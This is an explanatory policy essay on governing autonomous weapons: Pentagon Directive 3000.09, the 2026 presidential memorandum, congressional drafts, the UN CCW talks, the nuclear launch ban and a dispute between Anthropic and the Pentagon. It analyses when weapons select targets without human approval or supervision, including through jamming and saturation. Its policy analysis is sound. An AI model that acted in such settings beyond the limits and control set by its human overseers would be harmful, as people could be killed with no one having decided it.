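An autonomous weapon normally needs two approvals from senior department officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment when the weapon is used as planned, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The weapon must go through both reviews again if a change to its algorithms, its targets or where it will be used is substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval.

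Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act as autonomous ones;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if their targets are materiel (equipment, not people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel;
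- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The invented air base from the previous section shows how far these exemptions reach. In a declared attack, its software jams hostile drones unless the operator vetoes it, which makes the system an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It needs no senior review, because the base has people on it and drones are materiel. The exemption would still apply if the air force also let the software launch interceptors under the same supervision, even though this could drop burning debris on a house. That change would go through ordinary acquisition approval, and the directive's other requirements, including testing and appropriate human judgment, would remain. The air force would need the senior review before letting the software select people on foot near the fence as targets.

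In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials involved can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require a review afterward.

Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applies any of this. In September 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still saying little almost three years later.

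### What falls outside the directive

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, however autonomous, or to unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It therefore does not cover a surveillance drone that automatically selects whom to follow, or a naval mine that selects and engages its own targets.

The directive's most important exclusion now is probably the one for systems that are not weapon systems. NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, noted reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 US war on Iran. The directive covers software that points out targets to an operator if the software is part of a weapon system. A separate program that sends a target list to a headquarters is a decision support system, and on a plain reading the directive doesn't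 cover it, even if the list influences every later strike. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI still apply to such a program, but the directive's time and area limits, interface requirements and senior review do not.

### Does it require a human in the loop?

The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", and its approval process exists so that the department can develop and field weapons that select their own targets. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

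In June 2026, a defense official told NOTUS that, under the Pentagon's directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" whenever forces use autonomy. This misdescribes the directive, but it could be true of practice. Just Security found no report that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though it also found no direct denial from the department. The statement is also true in James Baker's broad sense, which counts the programmer as a human in the loop, but in that sense the autonomous coastal drone also has a human in the loop, even though it picks boats on its own.

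The confusion matters because a practice is easier to change than a directive. Even if every US weapon so far has had an operator choosing its targets, the department could field one without an operator under existing rules, as long as the required officials approved it.

### Why defenders want a flexible standard

The argument for the directive starts with how much the time available for a decision can vary between uses of force. If a warship's radar picks up an anti-ship missile 25 kilometers away, the crew has 83 seconds before it arrives at 300 meters per second, or 28 seconds at 900. A headquarters deciding whether to bomb a building may already have watched it for a week.

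A single rule for both cases would be either too slow for the ship or too lax for the building. Requiring a person to approve every shot suits the building, but on the ship, with four fast missiles inbound, a sailor would have less than half a minute to approve four launches, relying on the same radar as the software. That sailor would be in much the same position as the operator of the Army's rocket-defense system, who described the job as pressing a button. Requiring only that a person be able to stop the weapon suits the ship, but it would let a bomb fall on the building without anyone having looked at the evidence.

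Defenders can add that human judgment does not have to come at the last second. The directive asks for judgment over "the use of force", not over each shot, and its reviewers consider planning as well as employment. The ship's captain exercises judgment by deciding when to switch the defenses to automatic, in which direction, and with what civilian air traffic nearby. Those decisions may protect an airliner better than a hurried approval would. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations said the term was left vague because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's operating environment. It also depends on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail.

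A flexible standard should also stay current longer. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, told NOTUS that the current version was meant to adapt to new technologies. A 2012 rule written around that year's sensors and software would have needed replacing several times by now. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, made a similar point about AI policy in general, saying he expects new inventions to make it outdated within six months.

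### "Appropriate" has no definition

Critics reply that a standard that fits every weapon may not constrain any of them. The directive's glossary defines 17 terms, including "state transition matrix", but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, and Just Security reaches the same conclusion.

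A vague standard like "reasonable care" can work because courts have applied it for centuries, and people can read the cases to learn roughly what it requires. The Pentagon's reviewers may have built up something similar, but if so, the cases are secret. A contractor, a senator or an allied government cannot look up a weapon that failed the review because it left too little to human judgment. No one outside the Pentagon can check whether "appropriate" means the same under one administration as under the next.

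Accountability for mistakes is also a practical worry. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that the public and US allies fear legal and ethical exposure if an autonomous system kills civilians and there is no clear human decision-maker. The directive requires everyone involved to take care, but it is harder to show that a commander fell short without a written standard for how much judgment the commander had to exercise.

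The defenders are right that one fixed rule cannot serve both the ship and the building, but the standard need not stay undefined. A government could write a fixed rule for each class of use, setting a minimum level of human involvement. The directive's exemptions already do something close to this by distinguishing defense from attack, equipment from people, and supervised weapons from unsupervised ones. The department used those distinctions to decide which weapons need senior review, and it could also use them to specify how much human judgment each class of weapon requires.

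### Where the categories blur

Even people who accept the standard have trouble with the definitions. Just Security cites the Israeli Harpy as an early example of a weapon that chooses its own targets; it has been able to find and attack radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Newer cases are harder to classify because the classification often depends on what an operator did before the attack.

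In June 2025 Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight and strike even after losing the radio signal. That fits the semi-autonomous category. How to classify the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya is more disputed. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its use there against convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, rejects that conclusion. Wreckage and video are unlikely to settle the dispute, since a strike could look the same whether or not a person had chosen the target beforehand.

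The phrase "specific target group" causes a different problem. The glossary limits it to a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class, such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that aircraft had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one. If they may, the software has to decide which tanks belonged to the original formation, a judgment the commander never made. Otherwise, an enemy can defeat a semi-autonomous weapon by scattering.

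A rule written for this case could make the selection lapse after, say, 10 minutes, or for any tank more than a kilometer from where the formation stood. The swarm would then have to request a new selection. The directive sets similar but more general limits on time and area, and leaves the figures to the commander.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would bring targeting software under the directive and close the gap left by the exclusion for non-weapons. It would also place a heavy burden on reviewers, because the directive calls for new senior reviews when the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon change substantially, and a kill chain includes many programs that engineers update all the time. Reviewers would either be reviewing constantly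 or come to treat very few changes as substantial.

### The update that was due in September

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until September 3, to update it and required a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before.

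The memorandum does not specify how much human judgment the new version should require. The update must account for advances in AI, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, under which agencies adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers" to its use. That policy also requires all the AI they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This requirement is broader than the directive because it covers decision support systems as well as weapons. But the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and correct it as needed, which does not require anyone to exercise judgment before a drone fires. An officer who learns an hour later that the drone hit the wrong boat, and then grounds the other drones, has met that definition.

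The accountability provision is also narrower than some summaries suggest. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as placing accountability for AI use in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable, but the obligations listed in the provision concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. For the use of force, the directive's wording still matters most. A separate clause on contracts covers suppliers that restrict how the government uses their AI.

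Some in Congress objected to the speed. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from killing US troops by mistake. Gallego (2026) warned that such incidents could lead to restrictions on US bases and overflight rights, which would give adversaries a motive to provoke incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. He asked for answers by June 26. This worry applies more to a flexible standard than to a detailed one, because officials can lower the level of judgment they consider appropriate without changing the standard's wording.

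As of December 9, 2026, more than three months after the deadline, no updated directive was public, so any changes are unknown. The department may have missed the date or finished the text without releasing it. The 2023 version was cleared for public release, but the memorandum also calls for a classified annex, and some of the new rules could be placed there.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is building the organization that would use these weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and have the command working at a basic level by October 1, 2027. Unless a new directive appears first, the command's planners will work from definitions published in January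 2023.

### What Congress tried to add

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to give the standard more content. In June 2026 it approved a draft of the annual defense authorization act with a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association, the framework would oblige the department to build systems that:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an engagement;
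- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give the people in control enough monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

It would also put the directive's review process into law, set up a repository of incidents and bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the weapons. Most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee also took large parts of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill by Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, among them the idea that commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" for force.

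Taken literally, the framework's requirements for supervision and intervention are stricter than the directive, because they describe an operator-supervised weapon. No one can supervise or take manual control of a drone that hunts boats beyond radio range, so the framework would seem to rule it out, although the directive allows it after senior review. The requirements could also be read more loosely, to mean that a system must allow supervision whenever a link exists. The Pentagon would have good reason to prefer that reading, since jamming is common in the wars for which it is buying these drones.

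The committee added less on judgment itself. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the draft as barring lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS pointed out that the draft does not detail what that judgment would look like. The draft would put the directive's undefined phrase into law without defining it. That would still be some gain, because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive but needs Congress to change a statute. Horowitz, who was not very worried about the update, also thought Congress could make a difference by requiring in law that people make the decision to use force.

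Enforcement was another weak point. The framework relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm that weapons work as expected against a real enemy, but the department's budget request for the same year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text it had negotiated with the House. The procurement and research titles of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include sections on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones (section 113), autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels (section 226) and reconnaissance units built around drones (section 241). No heading in those two titles mentions human judgment, supervision or manual control. The Senate's framework may still be in the later titles, since these are only the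 first two in a bill of nine divisions. If the later titles keep the duty to allow supervision and apply it to every autonomous weapon, the Pentagon loses its unsupervised category. If they keep only "appropriate levels of human judgment", the three officials who review each weapon will still decide what that means.

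## The case for requiring a human decision before each use of force

Supporters of a fixed rule distrust the word "appropriate". They want to reserve certain decisions for people through a rule that no administration can loosen by reinterpreting a directive. Peter Asaro proposes the strictest version, in which a person decides before every use of lethal force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), many governments that favor a treaty and some soldiers would accept a weaker rule. Supporters also give different reasons for a rule, and some of those reasons support a stricter one than others do.

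### The legal argument

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, does not mention autonomous weapons, but two of its rules apply to them. Distinction requires an attacker to target only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that both rules presuppose a person judging a particular situation.

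A weapon that selects its own targets fires when its sensor data matches a general profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who switches it on therefore doesn't know which object it will hit, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the entire area and time it is active.

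Proportionality is hard to judge before launching an autonomous coastal drone to hunt patrol boats in a 10-kilometer square for 40 minutes. A patrol boat may be alone five minutes into the mission but next to a ferry with 200 passengers at minute 30. The commander who launched the drone could not have weighed those passengers against the value of sinking that boat. A programmer could forbid firing within 500 meters of a ferry, but would then be making the proportionality judgment months earlier, without knowing how much the boat would matter.

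Some lawful targets are easier to identify than others. The ICRC separates objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, from those that become military through their use. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers, then returns to carrying civilians. A weapon that recognizes the bus cannot determine whether it is carrying soldiers or civilians. People are the hardest case, because the law protects a soldier from the moment of surrender.

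This argument supports a weaker requirement than human approval of every shot. By the ICRC's reasoning, a commander can make the legal assessment in advance if strict limits leave few possible outcomes. A gun that shoots at incoming missiles over empty sea may meet that condition, but the drone among the ferries doesn't. Russia, which opposes a treaty, contends that existing rules already govern these weapons. The ICRC agrees that existing rules prohibit some of them, but it wants a treaty to specify which ones and add further prohibitions.

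### The moral argument

The moral argument does not depend on how well the software performs. Even if a machine made half as many mistakes as soldiers do when picking human targets, supporters of the rule would still object that nobody had decided that the particular person targeted should die. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, links that decision to accountability. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at UN talks in March, it argued that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control.

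A commander who switches on a weapon is responsible for what it does, as defenders of flexible rules can point out, but the commander answers for having taken a risk. If the weapon was well tested and the limits were sensible, the commander may have done nothing wrong, and the family of someone it killed by mistake will find nobody who chose to shoot.

The moral argument is meant to preserve the kind of responsibility that Ray Ramos took when he led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls authorizing fire on the wrong location in August 2009, which wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

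His accepting responsibility did not prevent the injuries, and people who agree about the facts can still disagree about whether to require a human decision. Those who think only the number of wrongful deaths matters should drop the requirement once machines make fewer mistakes than humans, while those who think people are also owed a human decision about their lives should keep it.

### The practical argument

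Ramos uses the same episode to argue that soldiers notice things a model misses. His platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it, but all of this evidence was misleading.

This example is odd evidence for human judgment, since the human made the mistake. Ramos accepts that software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he objects to letting it decide. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he argues that a soldier infers intent from the surroundings while software compares pixels with learned patterns. He thinks more data and computing power will not close that gap.

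That last claim is the weakest part of his case, because people have often said that AI could not do a task shortly before it did. His argument about deception is stronger. Enemies study what a weapon recognizes and imitate or hide it, so a model that does well in tests may do badly against them. But people can be deceived too, as his platoon was. It would take experiments with human reviewers, rather than one firefight, to show whether a human check catches enough of a machine's errors to justify the delay.

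### What meaningful human control demands

Campaigners use "meaningful human control" to rule out approval that is only a button press. In the version where the coastal drone fires only on an order, the operator sees a picture of a boat marked "hostile" and may press "fire". Whether that counts as control depends on four other conditions.

The operator has to understand the system well enough to know when to doubt it. If the software was trained on daylight pictures and tends to mistake customs launches for patrol boats at dusk, the operator needs to know that. A training course is not enough if the model has changed since the operator took it.

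The effects must also be foreseeable. The operator should know roughly what the warhead will do and what else is within its reach, and the drone must not switch to another boat on the way. Campaigners particularly stress this condition. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked states to restore a requirement that effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for the weapon.

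Claude reportedly helped with 1,000 attacks on the first day of the Iran war. One officer working without a break would have had 86 seconds to think about each one. Ten officers sharing the attacks and working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each, which might be enough to check a bridge but probably not an apartment building. A rule that requires a human decision therefore has to limit how many decisions each person makes.

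Finally, the operator must be able to refuse. That depends partly on the software, which must not fire by default when the operator hesitates. It also depends on the operator's unit. Even if the software offers a way to refuse, an operator is less free to use it when superiors count strikes per shift and require a report after every refusal but not after an approval.

The operator of the Army's rocket-defense gun is formally in the loop but has too little time to exercise meaningful control. An officer who studies one building for a week and then releases a bomb that guides itself there can have meaningful control without making a decision at the last second. Human Rights Watch would accept a ban on systems that lack "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful control", as long as the ban covers the same weapons.

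### Where supporters accept less than approval of every shot

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and with limits on targets, duration, area and scale. A person would have to supervise them effectively and be able to step in or shut them down in time.

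Navies and armies already follow much of this. According to the ICRC, they use most autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles and radars, away from civilians, and operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time, with mines the main exception.

The ICRC's rule would let a machine select equipment as targets under tight limits but reserve the choice of human targets for people. At the hypothetical air base, the software could launch interceptors at drones by itself during an attack if the base had cleared civilians from the area below and an operator could stop it. It could never select people near the fence as targets, even with the senior approval that would permit this under Pentagon policy. The unsupervised coastal drone would not meet the rule as long as ferries and trawlers use the same water, even though its targets are warships.

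Ramos proposes a similar limit based on where a weapon is used. He accepts that letting weapons choose their own targets may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but rejects it for close combat on the ground. His rule would usually lead to the same decisions as the ICRC's, because soldiers in close combat mostly shoot at people.

### The UN talks after November 2026

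Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

A group of government experts (the GGE) drafted possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The central provision of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the weapons' use and effects within the law. The phrase combines the Pentagon's term, "judgment", with the campaigners' term, "control", and "context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels". The measures listed below it were more specific. States were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and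 the number of engagements. They were also to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement, and that it could be shut down in time or would disable itself.

Several provisions disappeared before the group adopted its report in September 2026.

| Provision | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| States "shall refrain" from making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | The chair deleted it in September |
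| Use only against military objects | Absent from the July 2026 draft; the ICRC asked for a limit to objectives by nature |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation | Absent in December 2025, back in July 2026, deleted in September |
| Human review of targets that AI identifies, before an attack | Deleted in September |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Deleted in September |
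| References to design and development | Deleted in September |

The chair explained the first deletion in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened duties states already had. Switzerland said the chair's revised text was the minimum it could work from. On the last day, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors and secured most of the other deletions, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting.

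The text kept the general statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still called the result a sufficient basis for negotiations. But the deletions removed much of what would have made control meaningful. The text also no longer refers to design and development, so it applies less to the engineers and testers who determine what an operator can later understand.

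At the CCW's review conference, a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then weakened. At about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

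The experts have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that states put off deciding whether it will be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the U.S. delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward global governance when it voted against a UN resolution on military AI in 2025.

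The ICRC (2026) regretted that the compromise lacked a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The Swiss president of the conference called it a "significant step forward", but the ICRC's description is more accurate because each opponent can still block a binding text in 2028.

Supporters can also use Article 8 of the convention. As Stop Killer Robots (2026) explained before the conference, it lets any state propose a protocol, and if at least 65 members agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference. With 98 sympathetic states, a proposal could reach that threshold. A treaty would still bind only the states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The ICRC cites as precedents that ban and the one on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before armies had widely used such lasers, but time is running out to act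 that early on autonomous weapons.

### Nuclear launch

Governments agree most widely on requiring a human decision when the weapons are nuclear. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was a political commitment with no means of verification, but it came from two rivals who agree on little else about military AI.

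The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would make a similar rule binding on the US military. The Arms Control Association quotes the draft as barring AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike the Pentagon's directive, the draft has no exception for urgent need. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

The rule is easy to accept for nuclear weapons because launch is a single decision that a head of government expects to make in person, and saving a few seconds on it has little military value. A mistaken launch would also be far worse than any other error. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false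 alarm. This is the best single example for the practical argument, though it is only one incident.

The ban covers the launch decision but not all the steps leading up to it. In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed also forbidding the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association notes that the committee did not include her proposal. A president with ten minutes to choose among options ranked by software would still satisfy the rule on launch. Whether the president had meaningful control would depend on what the advisers knew about the software.

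### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to impose part of this rule by contract. It refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected those conditions on February 27 and blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight, and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly practical, and he accepted that better models might one day be reliable enough to run them. Pentagon officials wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. They argued that the law and the chain of command should limit military operations, and that a supplier should not have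 a veto.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The facts don't support that conclusion, because a government can refuse to let a contractor set its rules and still keep strict rules of its own. The inference would be stronger if the Pentagon had also loosened its directive, and the overdue revision will show whether it has.

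According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, requires a company to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying an AI system that troops depend on. This keeps a contract dispute from leaving a unit under fire without its software. But the rule also applies when the company finds a dangerous fault and wants to withdraw the model, so a usable policy would name a government official who can judge such a warning quickly.

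The episode shows how little a supplier's refusal can achieve by itself. The memorandum calls for models from several vendors, so the Pentagon can turn to another vendor if one refuses. Anthropic's condition on weapons also covered only fully autonomous ones, so it did not rule out helping people choose targets, which is how the military reportedly used Claude in Iran.

### Saturation attacks and jamming

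Critics of a fixed rule argue that it fails when an army needs its weapons most. At the invented air base, ten slow drones leave one operator 12 seconds for each, and sixty would leave two seconds. An enemy who knows that a person must approve every shot can send too many drones for the operators to approve each shot in time, or jam the link so that no approval arrives.

The point about saturation is decisive against Asaro's strict rule. Adding operators helps up to a point, but drones are cheaper than trained crews. The ICRC's version largely avoids this problem because it allows supervised defenses to fire at equipment, including incoming missiles and drones. People on foot can also attack in large numbers, but they approach far more slowly than missiles.

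Jamming is a harder objection for supporters to answer. They can reply that a person may choose the target before the link fails, as Ukraine's operators did when they attacked Russian airbases in Operation Spiderweb. This works for a parked bomber, which will still be a military target when the drone arrives, but it does not help a commander who wants to send drones beyond radio range to look for tanks that have moved. Asaro's rule would prohibit those drones from attacking, and the ICRC's would allow them to attack only where there were no civilians and someone could still intervene in time.

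Even when a human has approved the attack, as the rule requires, a drone that has locked on to a soldier may still kill him after he surrenders and gains the protection of the law. At 25 meters per second, the drone needs 40 seconds to cover the last kilometer. If the link fails at the start of that run and the soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, the operator cannot see the surrender or stop the drone. To prevent this, the rule would also have to require drones to break off an attack on a person whenever they lose contact with the operator. That would make such drones much less useful where jamming is constant, and would give an advantage to an enemy who ignored the rule.

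## The case for supervision in place of case-by-case approval

Because of crowded skies and jammed radios, some officers argue more broadly that people should set a machine's goals and limits in advance, watch it work, and step in only when something looks wrong, rather than approve its actions one at a time. General O'Shaughnessy asked the Senate for such a shift in 2020. Four years later, at an event covered by The Washington Times (2024), Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, doubted that a human could still be in the loop for every autonomous decision. He added that someone would always be accountable. At the same event, Colonel Matt Strohmeyer described a move from human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions.

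Existing policy leaves room for supervision in place of case-by-case approval. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that the Pentagon requires a human in the loop. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight", which describes a supervisor's role at least as well as an approver's. Nuclear weapons are an exception. DiNapoli notes that White House policy bars agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of these weapons.

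### How a supervised gun works

Navies have relied on supervision for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun with an automatic mode, has been a last defense for US warships against missiles since 1980.

1. The captain, or a watch officer who holds the captain's authority to fire, orders the mode. A sailor sets it at a panel in the ship's combat information center or at another panel near the gun.
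2. The search radar sweeps the sky. The computer discards contacts that are moving away, that cannot hit the ship, or that fly too slowly or too fast to fit its threat settings.
3. A second radar locks onto a threatening contact, and the computer works out where to aim.
4. The gun opens fire at up to 4,500 rounds a minute. The radar follows both the target and the stream of shells, and the computer shifts the aim to bring the two together.
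5. The computer judges whether it has destroyed the target, stops firing and looks for the next one.

An operator can override the Phalanx to break off an engagement, or can switch the gun to manual. In manual mode the gun still finds and tracks the threat and recommends firing, but the operator has to fire it, so a single switch moves the human from on the loop to in the loop. The operator of the Army's land version, which defends against rockets, certifies each target. The choice between the two arrangements is therefore more a matter of policy than engineering.

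The Department of Defense describes the Phalanx, a ship's gun, as built for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". Its effective range is about 1,500 meters. A missile at 300 meters per second covers that in five seconds, and one at 900 meters per second in less than two. An operator who first notices a mistake when the gun starts firing has very little chance of correcting it. The override is more useful a minute earlier, when a friendly helicopter asks to land and the crew puts the gun on hold before the helicopter approaches. The crew therefore exercises most of its control over a Phalanx by choosing the mode.

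Crews have erred both by leaving the Phalanx on standby and by leaving it in automatic mode. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf while its Phalanx was on standby, killing 37 sailors. In February 1991 the Phalanx on another frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode when the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips, to confuse an incoming missile. The Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff, and several shells hit the Missouri but killed nobody. A rule requiring approval of every shot might have prevented the hits on the Missouri, but it would not have helped the Stark.

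The Phalanx is an easy case for supervision. It protects one ship, fires only at objects flying toward it, and covers a small volume of air that the crew can usually keep clear. The Pentagon's directive exempts such guns from senior review. Supporters want to extend supervision to drone swarms, long-range patrols and the selection of targets on land, where fewer of those conditions hold.

### Speed, numbers, jamming and rivals

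The argument from speed is very strong when the enemy sets the pace, as when an incoming missile leaves an officer no time to think. It is much weaker when the attacker chooses the pace. A headquarters that wants to strike 1,000 targets in a day instead of 100 may gain a real advantage, but it is usually not under immediate attack. Its commander can take more time over a doubtful building, weighing the military advantage lost by the delay against the risk of a mistake.

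Supervision has a less obvious advantage when there are many decisions to make, because it lets people give more time to the hard ones. With 60 drones inbound, the air base's operator has two seconds to approve each shot. If the software instead handles the clear cases and passes on three doubtful ones, the operator has 40 seconds for each of those, long enough to study a picture. This extra time is the best argument for intervening by exception. It could protect the ambulance service's drone better than 60 hurried approvals would, provided the software picks out the right three cases.

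Jamming also pushes armies away from case-by-case approval. Just Security describes the V2U, an exploding drone Russia deployed in February 2025 that can keep operating where jamming blocks radio control. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. A Ukrainian swarm also reportedly struck without human input near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, but Ukraine denies fielding such weapons.

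Jamming is an awkward argument for supervision, however, because a jammer that blocks an operator's approval also blocks the information a supervisor needs and the order to stop. Once the link is lost, a supervised drone must either break off or continue with the human out of the loop. Anyone who uses jamming to justify delegation is therefore defending unsupervised weapons, and has to show that the limits set before launch are enough by themselves.

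The remaining reason is competition with rivals. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy head of US Army Futures Command, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. He gave the example of a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* warns of entering "a machine-speed fight with a dial-up mindset", though Scale sells AI to the military and would profit if the Pentagon agreed.

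A rival's willingness to delegate doesn't prove that delegation works, because a weapon that fires at anything that moves will waste ammunition on false targets such as livestock. A rival's delegation matters when its machines both act sooner and choose targets well enough to win. This has plainly happened with anti-ship missiles. It is harder to show for attacks on land, where hitting the wrong target ten seconds sooner gives no advantage.

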